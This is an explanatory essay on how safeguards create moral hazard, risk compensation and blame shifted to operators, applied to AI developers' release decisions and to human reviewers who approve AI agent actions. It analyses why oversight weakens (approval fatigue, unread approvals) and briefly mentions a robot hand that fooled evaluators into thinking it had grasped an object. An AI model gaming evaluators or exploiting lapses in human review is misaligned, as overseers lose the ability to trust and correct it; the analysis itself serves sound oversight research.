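# How safety measures create moral hazards and shift burdens onto the people who carry them out

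## What moral hazard, risk compensation and moral crumple zones are

A safeguard is a device, rule or check added to a system to make harm less likely. Seat belts are safeguards, and so is a pilot who watches an autopilot. A newer kind is the permission prompt, a request for a person's approval before an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as editing files or sending email) takes an action. People can respond to safeguards in ways that reduce the protection. A driver with better brakes may drive faster. A company may use an unreliable machine because an employee is there to catch its mistakes, and that employee may then be blamed for a mistake they had no real chance of catching. Three terms describe most of these effects: moral hazard, risk compensation and the moral crumple zone.

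### Moral hazard

Moral hazard means taking more risk, or less care, because someone else bears part of the cost. The term comes from fire insurance. Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, found its earliest use in an American underwriting guide of 1862, which defined it as danger "proceeding from motives to destroy property by fire, or permit its destruction". Insurers applied the label to people as well as to situations. In 1867 the insurer Aetna had its agents ask whether an applicant was peaceable or quarrelsome, popular or disliked, and warned them never to write a policy that let the owner profit from a loss. Insurers charged more to cover a wooden house than a brick one, but they refused to cover an applicant of doubtful character at any price.

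Economists set aside the insured person's character and studied the temptation, which they called an incentive. Kenneth Arrow brought the term "moral hazard" into health economics in a 1963 article on medical care, using it for the tendency of insured people to use more treatment. Mark Pauly answered in 1968 that this was a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", a passage reproduced in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*. In the same comment, reprinted as *The economics of moral hazard* (2010), Pauly wrote that a fully insured patient demands care "as though it had a zero price". The cost of the extra treatment is spread over everyone who holds the policy, so no single patient has a reason to hold back, and all of them pay a higher premium. Arrow accepted the point about full insurance but replied that profitable behavior can still be immoral, giving Judas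 Iscariot as an example. He argued that an economy works well only where trust keeps people from cheating even when they would profit from it. Later economists, as Baker observes, mostly modelled the incentives and left out trust. That omission matters for safeguards because a nurse or a pilot may take care out of professional conscience, whatever the incentives are.

Arrow and Pauly were writing about ex post moral hazard, which is higher spending after someone falls ill. With safeguards, the concern is mostly ex ante moral hazard, which is taking less care beforehand. The evidence for the two kinds is not equally strong. In *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Grignon, Hurley and colleagues report that health economists have tended to treat the ex ante kind as minor, because no insurance contract covers pain or the risk of dying. They cite a review from 2000 that found only four empirical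 studies of it.

Insurers usually cannot see how careful policyholders were, so they cannot simply require care and refuse to pay the careless. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) treats this as the defining condition of moral hazard, which arises because one party's actions are hidden from the other, so no contract can depend on them. In Holmstrom's model, an agent chooses an action, such as how much effort to make, and that action and luck together produce an outcome. The other party (the principal) sees only the outcome and has to decide how the two will share it.

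In one of Holmstrom's examples of hidden action, the owner of a machine hires a repairer, whose effort determines how long the machine runs on average. If the owner can observe effort, the best contract pays a flat 1/4 on condition that the repairer supplies an effort of 1. If the owner sees only the running time x, the best contract (with the same weight on the repairer's interests) pays (x/2 + 1/4)². This is 1/16 for a machine that fails at once, 1/4 for one that lasts the average time under this contract, and more for one that lasts longer. The repairer now supplies an effort of only 1/2, so the machine runs half as long on average.

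The general rule behind the example, for a principal who is indifferent to risk, is

1 / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a)

Here s(x) is the agent's pay after outcome x, and U′ is the value to the agent of one more unit of money. f is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of outcome x when the agent takes care a, and fₐ is the change in that probability when the agent takes slightly more care. The constant λ sets the agent's basic share. Holmstrom proves that μ is greater than zero, so pay rises above the flat level after outcomes that care makes more likely and falls below it after outcomes that care makes less likely. Applied to accident insurance, the rule yields the deductible, the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. The other remedy is monitoring. Holmstrom shows that even imperfect information about the agent's action can leave both parties better off,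 as long as it adds to what they can infer from the outcome.

Both remedies have limits. A deductible makes the agent pay for bad luck as well as carelessness, so the agent carries what Holmstrom calls "excess responsibility for the outcome". According to Baker, the theory also assumes that money compensates for the loss, that people control the dangers around them, that care takes effort and is effective, and that the insurer does not make payment depend on care. Baker thinks the first two assumptions are clearly false for injuries at work and from consumer products.

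### Risk compensation

Risk compensation is riskier behaviour in response to added protection. It does not require anyone else to bear the harm. A driver wearing a seat belt still suffers any injury from a crash, but may drive faster because each increase in speed now carries a smaller expected injury and saves as much time as before. People also take more care when danger rises. As John Adams remarks in the essay *Moral Hazard*, everyone slows down at a sharp bend in the road.

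Writers often treat moral hazard and risk compensation as the same thing. Adolph objects to this in a teaching note, *Misapplying moral hazard* (2019). Flood insurance that leads people to build expensive houses on a flood plain is moral hazard, because the insurer takes over a purely financial loss. A seat belt transfers no such loss. Adolph also doubts the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 thesis that belts encourage recklessness, arguing that nobody gambles with a body that no amount of money can replace. That argument shows that belted drivers have strong reasons to be careful, but they may still be less careful than before, and only measurement can determine the size of any change.

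The distinction between moral hazard and risk compensation affects which remedies work. A deductible works by making insured people bear some of the cost they had passed to the insurer. It does little about a driver who takes more risks because of a seat belt, since the belt didn't shift the driver's losses to anyone else. Many real cases are mixed, though. When a belted driver speeds up, the driver accepts some of the added danger and pedestrians bear the rest. The pedestrians' share is moral hazard in the full sense.

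The offset is the share of the safety gain that risk compensation cancels. Suppose a new device would cut deaths on a road from 100 a year to 60 if everybody drove as before, but people drive faster and deaths fall only to 70. The device saves 30 lives a year instead of 40, so the offset is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. An offset of 100 per cent means the device saves no lives, and a higher offset means it increases deaths.

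### The moral crumple zone

An insurer contracts to take on other people's losses in exchange for a premium, but the operator of a machine, the person who runs or watches it, can end up with other people's losses without any such agreement. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system over which they had limited control (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019; preprint posted April 2016). The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

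Elish's term covers more than scapegoating, because a moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing a person to blame, through the way rules divide up a task. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although software does most of the flying on many flights. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Decades of research have found that people do badly when they must step into an emergency at the last minute. If the handover fails despite that notice, the software has still met its standard, so the fault falls to the pilot.

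Elish based the concept on press coverage and official reports of accidents, chiefly the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Elish acknowledges that the operators made errors, but argues that designers, managers and regulators also shaped what happened and drew less attention. Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish also studies public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability, so the article does not measure how much operators actually pay or how severely they are punished.

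Holmstrom's formula helps to show why this kind of blame is wasteful as well as unfair. Under the formula, penalties are worth imposing only in proportion to how much the agent's care changes the odds. If an operator could not have affected the outcome, fₐ is zero and a penalty does not improve safety.

Automation complacency and automation bias make an operator's position worse. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less closely when it usually works. Elish cites research that found pilots' awareness generally fell as automation increased. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, as when a nurse gives the dose shown on a screen although the patient's chart plainly calls for a smaller one.

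### Three channels

These ideas describe three channels through which a safeguard can lose part of its value or shift its cost onto somebody else.

The protected person takes less care. This includes the driver who speeds up and the householder who stops locking the door, whether or not anyone else bears the consequences.

A reviewer or operator can be given blame or work without the means to judge what the system is doing. A reviewer is a person who must approve or reject a system's proposed actions or outputs. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla plan for drivers to approve each automated lane change by using the turn signal. A driver who has watched the road can do that sensibly. Someone facing a long run of permission prompts about unfamiliar code may have no basis for an answer, and may also develop approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a reviewer handles more requests. Either approval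 is equally good evidence of who approved the action, whether or not that person understood it.

The organisation takes more risk because a safeguard exists. The organisation may be the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which puts it to use, and often one company is both. The organisation may release a stronger system, or release it sooner or with fewer other precautions, because it relies on a check that works less well in practice than on paper.

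Blaming operators for accidents can weaken an organisation's incentive to prevent them. Baker points out that in almost any relationship, holding one party liable for a harm weakens the incentive of the others to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident will cost 100 unless the deployer pays 50 for a fix. The fix is worth buying for the group as a whole. But if the operator would absorb 70 of the accident's cost in blame and penalties, the deployer would save only 30 by preventing it, so it doesn't pay for the fix. The operator would want the fix but has no authority to buy it.

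The same arithmetic applies to taking more risk. If rushing a launch earns the deployer 40 and causes that same accident, the deployer gains 10 overall, while everyone together is 60 worse off.

The example assumes that the operator does not charge for the risk, which will not always be true. Operators who expected the 70 and could bargain over it would demand higher wages or refuse the job, and the cost would return to the deployer. The mechanism should therefore be strongest where operators do not know the risk or cannot bargain.

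A safeguard can have all of these effects and still reduce harm overall. The device with the 25 per cent offset saves 30 lives a year. Elish, who writes about the people automation leaves exposed, notes in a footnote that highly automated aircraft have made air travel significantly safer. Baker wrote largely to attack the slogan "less is more", the inference that people would be safer with less protection because protection weakens incentives. That inference depends on the size of the effect, which the theory does not establish. To justify removing a safeguard on these grounds, one would have to show an offset above 100 per cent, or burdens on other people, including operators, that outweigh the harm it prevents.

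## Models in which safer technology leads to more risk

An offset above 100 per cent can occur even when nobody is careless or badly informed. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) derives one from a model of a single AI developer that knows the risks exactly. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and many disputes about whether safety research could backfire are disagreements about one of its assumptions.

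### One developer without rivals

People outside the company do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is and how widely it deploys it. Deployment leads either to catastrophe or to survival, and the probability of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

The probability of avoiding a catastrophe falls with capability (C) and rises with safety work, and a developer that deploys nothing (C = 0) causes no catastrophe. The developer's payoff is 0 after a catastrophe and C + k after survival, where C is scaled so that one unit of capability is worth one unit of payoff to the developer. The constant k is how much better life without the technology is than the catastrophe. It is positive for anyone who would rather do without AI than die from it.

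The developer picks the C that maximises P(C + k). Adding a little capability raises the payoff after survival in the proportion 1/(C + k) and cuts the chance of survival in the proportion 1/S. It pays to add more until the two proportions are equal, which happens when C + k = S. The optimum is therefore

C = S − k

or zero when S is at most k, since then even the first unit of capability costs more in risk than it is worth. Putting this C back into the formula for survival gives P = exp(k/S − 1). For positive k, that number goes down as S goes up.

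When k = 1 and S is 1, the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain. When S is 2, the developer sets C at 1 and the probability of survival falls to 0.61. When S is 4, the developer sets C at 3 and the probability falls to 0.47. If C had stayed at 1 as S rose from 2 to 4, the probability would have risen from 0.61 to 0.78, so the increase in C offsets about 178 per cent of that gain.

Doubling S halves the proportional drop in survival probability from each extra unit of capability, so the developer doubles C + k. Because k stays fixed, C more than doubles (here it triples), which raises C/S and makes survival less likely. With k = 0, C would exactly double, fully offsetting the safety gain and leaving the survival probability at 0.37 for every S. Safety work raises survival in this version only if k is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without AI worse than the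 catastrophe. The result does not depend on the exponential formula. If the survival probability is 1 − C²/S and k is 0, the developer always ends up with a two-thirds chance of survival.

The assumption doing most of the work is that C can grow for ever. In practice there is a limit to what a company could gain from its technology at any given time, even if safety were no concern. Suppose that limit is C = 3:

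| Safety work S | C with no limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

With the limit in place, survival first falls and then rises as S increases. Once the developer is deploying all it usefully can, further safety work no longer leads it to deploy more, so none of the safety gain is offset. Survival recovers slowly, returning to its S = 2 level of 0.61 only when S reaches 6. Trammell's historical example is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was common, more safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers gain very little from a pilot who flies recklessly.

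In this model, safety work acts like a cut in the price of capability. The developer chooses between two goods, capability and survival. Doubling S lets it have twice as much capability at the same chance of survival, just as halving the price of a good lets a shopper buy twice as much for the same money. Trammell compares this to an improvement in carrot farming. When carrots get cheaper, people buy more of them, and if they see potatoes as a close substitute, they buy fewer potatoes. The comparison suggests favoring safety work that lowers the price of survival instead, such as making a moderately capable system safer without doing the same for a far more powerful one kept off the market out of fear.

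So far the developer has judged its safeguards correctly. Suppose instead that S is 2 and somebody adds a safeguard that does nothing, but the developer believes it has doubled S to 4. The developer raises C from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 0.61 to exp(−3/2), or 0.22. A developer that always believes S is twice its true value runs too much risk at every level of S, but this constant error doesn't change whether extra safety work raises or lowers survival. Compensation increases when the developer overrates the improvement in S, and it shrinks when the developer underrates the improvement. If the developer believes S is only the square root of its true value, raising S from 4 to 16 looks like a rise from 2 to 4, so C goes from 1 to 3 and true survival improves from 0.78 to 0.83.

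*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how such overestimates could arise in AI alignment, the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Training can make a system look aligned when it isn't. For example, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made human evaluators think it had grasped the object. A technique may also work on current systems but fail on more capable ones, and a company may do safety work mainly for appearances.

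In Trammell's model, the offset exceeds 100 per cent when the developer prefers life without the technology to the catastrophe and is deploying far less than it would if safety were no concern. Heroin may meet both conditions. It kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its danger keeps people away from it, and Trammell thinks that a heroin exactly as safe as alcohol would probably kill more people than alcohol does now. He still expects most offsets to be partial, because the second condition often fails and because people take time to respond to a safeguard, during which the risk is lower. A developer that has already committed to a level of C when the safety work arrives also can't adjust it in response.

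### The dangerous valley

In the example with k = 1, the developer's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as survival falls from 1 to 0.61 to 0.47. By its own standards the developer is right to accept the extra risk, and anyone with the same stakes would agree. People with different stakes would disagree, so the example involves moral hazard as well as risk compensation. Someone who would die in the catastrophe but has little share in the gains from C is worse off because of the safety work.

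Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for the region where the developer's interests and society's diverge. A very badly aligned system is too risky even for a selfish developer to release, and a very well aligned one is safe enough for everybody. In between, release is worth the risk to the developer but not to society. To use invented numbers, suppose a release gains the developer 10 and society, including the developer, 20, while a disaster would cost the developer 100 and society 1,000. The developer releases the system if the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 2 per cent. Safety work that reduces the chance from 15 per cent to 5 per cent therefore leads to a release with an expected loss to society of 30. If further work reduces the chance to below 2 per cent, society can expect to gain from the release.

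This risk arises even without a rival, when the developer's only choice is whether to release. Guest and colleagues base their remedies on the gap between the two thresholds. A licensing body could refuse releases in the valley, and developers could agree in advance to share profits above some very high level, which would reduce how far their gains exceed their share of the risk. They also recommend limiting how many organisations can make such a release alone. They still call alignment research "extremely valuable". In a rough ranking of four ways it could do harm, they put the valley third, behind the false sense of security and the possibility that alignment work speeds up AI capabilities more than it improves safeguards.

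### Rivals

Competition gives a developer another reason to use a safety gain to increase capability. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, offer a tool for exploring this, built with a research group called Modeling Cooperation. The model uses a curve to show the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, making a system with the same performance safer. It also lets companies reach higher performance at the old level of risk. Companies afraid of losing to a rival move along the curve to get that performance, which can use up the entire safety gain.

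The safety gain remains when companies are already at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where going further is prohibitively expensive. This is the same limit on C. Small safety improvements therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary and have no more risk to take. When companies are somewhat cautious, a small improvement may not help, and only a large one is sure to. The group also lists exceptions, including safety insights that don't carry over to higher performance and improvements that only the leading company receives.

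Competition could push the offset past 100 per cent, but Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely" in practice because it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, reaches the same result with a different model. Two rival states are learning about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state may benefit from waiting because it can deploy without risk once it has full knowledge. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures enmity.

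In one of their worked cases, e is 0.3, one state is ahead, and a state that holds back to a weaker version runs a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time it deploys. The risk of the most capable version varies. When it is above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys anything while one of them leads, and if the other catches up, both use the weaker version. When it is below about 17 per cent, both deploy their most capable version at every stage. Solving the model on either side of these thresholds shows that the race ends in disaster about 4 per cent of the time when the most capable version has a 22 per cent risk, and about 17 per cent of the time when that risk is cut to 16 per cent. Even if safety research lowers the risk to 5 per cent, the race still ends in disaster about 5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than when the risk was 22 per cent.

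These figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing course alone), so they assume that the two states coordinate on it. The result also depends on enmity. Bitter enemies deploy the most capable version even when it is very risky, so making it safer helps over a wider range. Lower enmity never raises the minimum risk in the cases Stafford and colleagues examined.

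Their model also implies that a state slightly behind may gamble more than one that is level, provided that it hates losing and has a fair chance of winning with what it already has. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a laboratory. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also adjusted their choices to what their opponent had just done. This supports the idea that falling behind puts pressure on racers to take risks, but it doesn't show how they respond when the unsafe option becomes less dangerous.

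"Safer" can mean two different things in a race, and they can have opposite effects. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady speed of its own. As long as the leading firm stays level with safety research or behind it, there is no danger. Beyond that point a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, at a certain rate per unit of time, the hazard λ. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, keeping exactly level with safety research. When the hazard is constant, pacing cannot last if

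λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

and racing is not an equilibrium if

λ > (1 − g)α

Between the two cutoffs, either can happen. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Two firms facing a hazard of 1.2 can pace themselves and never run any risk. If a safeguard reduces the hazard to 0.4, they can no longer pace themselves, and if both race, disaster eventually occurs. But if safety research also speeds up, to g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms can pace themselves again with the hazard still at 0.4. In this model, making an accident less likely for a firm that has run ahead encourages racing, while faster safety research reduces what a firm gains by running ahead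 and so favours restraint.

### Safeguards that only cautious developers adopt

Safety research might also do harm by giving reckless developers an advantage, even if no developer takes more risk than before. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an April 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Where no law requires a new safeguard, only cautious labs adopt it. This slows them down, because testing takes computing power and a failed test can mean retraining a model. Investors prefer the faster labs, and better models help their owners build the next ones, so a small lead grows. Eventually, a more reckless lab leads the field than would have without the research.

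The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to less cautious competitors, for example by delaying a release for extra tests. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found a related problem in a model where developers divide computing power between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often made disaster more likely, while subsidising a much more safety-conscious one usually made it less likely. A large enough subsidy to any single developer could bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero, because the others could no longer compete and the subsidised developer could concentrate on safety.

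The weakest step, as the post acknowledges, is the claim that safeguards slow a lab down enough to matter. The leading labs had similar capabilities when the post appeared, despite their different attitudes to safety. Many alignment techniques also make a system more useful, as Guest and colleagues point out, so a reckless lab has commercial reasons to adopt them. Customers may also give labs a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which firms that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it fails and will pay more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety, but the paper mostly leaves competition among several providers, the post's subject, to future work.

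Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing through the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. In the main version of the model, when one lab adopts the slower pace that would suit all three, its rivals also slow down, but only part of the way. The industry is still much less safe than it would be under a common rule. In Gan's illustrative scenario, racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a common rule on research effort reduces it to 4.1 per cent. If the race continues but every lab must use a quarter of its computing power for safety, up from 5 per cent, the chance falls to 53.6 per cent. Safety effort therefore still reduces risk in this model during a race, but by far less than slowing down together does.

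### Whether developers are holding back

A reader of Trammell's essay objected soon after it appeared that safety work can backfire only if developers are showing "meaningful restraint", that is, if fear of accidents makes them build far less than they otherwise would. The reader saw little such restraint in AI and thought it might never come. If companies are already going at full speed, C is at its limit and safety work is purely good. If restraint did come, the greatest danger might be the one developer that thinks the risk is far smaller than the others do. A good deal of safety research helps people agree on how large the risk is, which would make such an outlier less likely.

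Trammell largely agreed about the present. He had already conjectured in the essay that safety concerns were not holding AI back by much, and he replied that he had not meant to claim that compensation was a large effect in AI. He disagreed about the future, arguing that even a selfish developer would have reason to wait before releasing a system that could bring enormous benefits if it worked but might kill everyone if it did not. Each improvement in safety could then bring the release closer. He welcomed the point about research that measures risk, since telling developers that a system is dangerous does not make it easier for them to increase capability.

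Statements by company leaders in 2026 fit both positions. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), quotes both men and models the situation they describe, in which each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If a firm would learn too late that its rival had stopped, both may carry on until disaster.

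A company in that position wants to hold back but is not doing so. By the reader's argument, safety work there would prompt little extra risk-taking and should mostly help. An agreement to slow down would change this, because companies would then be building much less capable systems than they could, and a new safeguard might become a reason to relax the agreement. The policies Trammell suggests, which raise S and limit C at the same time, would guard against that, but an agreement that sets the limit by how safe the systems seem would not.

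### What the models cannot settle

None of these models gives an estimate of the offset for any real technology. Nobody has measured k, and C is in units of the developer's own satisfaction, so one more unit might be a minor upgrade or a transformation of the industry. Small changes in these quantities can reverse the result. In the table above, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers survival and doubling it from 4 to 8 raises it, and an observer who did not know the limit on C could not tell which case applied. Gan's percentages have the same weakness, because they rest on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on a contest intensity that Gan fitted so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research.

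Companies may also choose safeguards for reasons other than how much they reduce risk. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that such models suit a developer that chooses whatever reduces risk most for its cost. A company under pressure from regulators, staff or the public chooses whatever satisfies them, which may do little for safety. More safety research then won't necessarily make the company safer, and a company that has satisfied its critics may feel free to go ahead. The models can't show whether AI companies have in fact released stronger systems because of their safeguards, which has to be checked against the companies' records.

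Delay makes the offset hard to measure even where records are good. A safeguard reduces accidents as soon as it starts working, but the riskier behaviour may take years to develop as people notice that the danger has fallen. A study that ends early would overestimate the safeguard's benefit. Trammell makes the same point about research, arguing that we can infer little about the long-run effect of last month's safety paper from the fact that no company has sped up because of it. Drivers and athletes can respond within a single trip or match, so field studies can measure their offsets more directly.

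## Why a reviewer who cannot judge an action approves it

The developers in those models choose how much risk to run, while a reviewer makes a smaller decision, often many times a day. Suppose an AI agent asks permission to run a command that will change a company's customer database. The reviewer can approve the command unread, refuse it, or read it and then decide. Comparing what the reviewer gains and loses from each choice shows why honest people may stop reading, and why heavier penalties may not make them start again.

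### The reviewer's decision

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let p be the chance that the action is bad, and L the reviewer's loss if a bad action goes through, such as a lost job or a lawsuit. Refusing costs the reviewer r in delay and annoyed colleagues. Reading the request properly takes effort c, and d is the chance that reading reveals the fault in a bad action. On average:

- approving unread costs pL
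- refusing costs r
- reading first costs about c + p(1 − d)L

The last formula is approximate because it leaves out false alarms and the small cost of refusing the bad actions that reading reveals.

Let p = 0.001, r = 20 and c = 2. A reviewer who is a database engineer would spot nine faults in ten (d = 0.9), while a salesperson given the same job would spot one in ten (d = 0.1).

| Reviewer | Loss L | Approve unread | Refuse | Read first | Cheapest choice |
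|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5,000 | 5 | 20 | 2.5 | Read |
| Salesperson | 5,000 | 5 | 20 | 6.5 | Approve unread |
| Engineer | 50,000 | 50 | 20 | 7 | Read |
| Salesperson | 50,000 | 50 | 20 | 47 | Refuse |

If the penalty is multiplied by ten, the engineer still reads the actions, but the salesperson goes from approving everything to refusing everything, which blocks about 999 good actions for each bad one it stops. The company wanted a reviewer to tell good actions from bad, and the salesperson does not do this under either penalty.

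No other penalty would help. Reading has its best chance of being the cheapest choice when L = r/p, the point at which approving and refusing both cost r. Reading then costs c + (1 − d)r, which is less than r only if

d > c/r

With these numbers, a reviewer gains by reading only if d is above 0.1, and the salesperson's d is exactly 0.1. The condition doesn't depend on p or L, so a reviewer whose d is below 0.1 never gains by reading, whatever the stakes.

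Liability can work well on someone who is able to judge. If the engineer stood to lose less than about 2,200, it would make sense to approve actions without reading them, and one in 1,000 would go wrong. A loss of 5,000 makes reading worthwhile, and only one action in 10,000 goes wrong. Above 180,000, even the engineer refuses everything.

A manager who dislikes refusals might make them more costly for the salesperson. If r rises to 60 while L is 50,000, reading becomes the salesperson's cheapest choice, with an average cost of 47 per request compared with 50 for approving unread. The log then shows a person reading every request, but nine in ten faults still get through, and the salesperson bears an average loss of 45 per request on top of the effort of reading.

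*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about people who check code written by AI. It recommends making proper checking take less effort than accepting the work unread. It also warns that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions apply to reviewing its actions.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows all the odds, so ignorance about the AI is not what stops people reading. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, reach a similar result for a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. If a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β and working it out takes effort λ, the person does best to accept whenever

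P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ/(γ + β)

If λ is 1 and γ + β is 10, these incentives favour deferring to an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, even for a person who would be right 90 per cent of the time.

Neither calculation includes conscience, which might keep an engineer reading even if the penalties were lower but would not help a salesperson understand database commands.

### Better AI and less attention

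The engineer's choice also depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. With L at 5,000, reading is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.00044. Suppose the developer improves the agent so that p falls from 0.001 to 0.0004. Approving unread now costs 2 and reading costs 2.2, so the engineer stops reading. The AI makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but the number that get past the engineer rises from one in 10,000 actions to four in 10,000, so the offset is well above 100 per cent. The AI's error rate has to fall below one in 10,000 before the company is better off than it was at the start.

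*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds such jumps in a more general model of workers who can hand tasks to an AI. A small change in the ability of either the worker or the AI can make the worker switch abruptly between doing the task, delegating it with checks and delegating it without them. The jumps arise whenever checking takes time or effort and workers follow their own interests, so they don't depend on a particular formula.

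Attention can also fade gradually. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation in which a worker and an AI both try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The AI succeeds with probability E. The worker succeeds with probability e, which rises with effort. If the AI has the final say, the organisation uses the worker's finding only when the AI has found nothing, which happens in a fraction 1 − E of cases. The worker therefore adds effort until

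(1 − E)b = g′(e)

Here b is what the worker gains when their preferred project goes ahead, and g′(e) is the burden of slightly more effort. If the worker has the final say, the left-hand side becomes (1 − βE)b, where β is the fraction of b that the worker gets from the AI's choice. Since β is at most 1, having the final say never reduces effort and usually increases it. A better AI reduces effort in both cases, because the worker loses less by not knowing the answer.

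This can leave the organisation worse off. In a worked case, Athey and colleagues set b at 1 and the cost of effort at e²/2. Suppose also that the worker's favourite project is worth 80 per cent as much to the organisation as its own favourite. Without an AI, the worker always finds a project and the organisation gets 0.8. If the organisation gives the final say to an AI that succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time, the worker's effort falls to 0.625 and the organisation gets only 0.69. The AI must succeed 75 per cent of the time for the organisation to get 0.8 again.

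An organisation in this position might choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or keep people in charge of decisions that the AI makes better. Athey told Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, that "you might still want to let humans be in charge" because it motivates them to pay attention. The model also allows for an "antagonistic" AI, which recommends projects the worker dislikes, giving the worker a reason to find a better one. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same tension in recruitment, where firms want managers to stay alert enough to overrule an algorithm's advice.

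Better AI does not always have this effect. Athey and colleagues prove that the organisation always gains from a more reliable AI if the worker's interests differ enough from the organisation's, or if effort falls only slowly as the AI improves. They do not estimate how fast effort falls in any real workplace. The worker in their model also gains something from finding the right project, and a worker who gains little makes little effort even with full authority. A reviewer of an agent's routine commands may gain nothing from a correct approval.

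Paying for accuracy becomes expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies workers who check AI output and whose pay depends on whether the final result is correct. When pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the pay needed to maintain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Similarly, in the engineer's case, the smallest loss that makes reading worthwhile rises from about 2,200 to about 22,000 when p falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Other ways of tying pay to accuracy may slow the growth, but Yin, Su and Li prove that none can stop it.

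Their solution is to plant faults and pay a bonus for catching them. If one request in 100 contained a planted fault, a bonus of a little over 222 would make reading requests worthwhile for the engineer, however rare real faults became. The salesperson would need a bonus of more than 2,000 and would still miss nine real faults in ten. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to tell them apart.

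The effect of a bonus depends on how it is designed. Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses with 180 people who classified distorted images with an AI's help. A bonus for correct independent answers, offered only where the AI was unsure, reduced over-reliance and improved results. A flat bonus on every image encouraged people to pursue the bonus in ways that made them less accurate.

### A reviewer who tires

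A company could send every action its agent proposes to a reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives a formula that supports this for high-stakes work. The formula adds the cost of reviewing some actions to the expected harm from the rest, so reviewing everything gives the lowest total when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review. But the formula leaves out harm from approved actions, which assumes that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch one in ten, a review removes only a tenth of the expected harm, so that harm must be more than ten times the cost of a review to justify reviewing.

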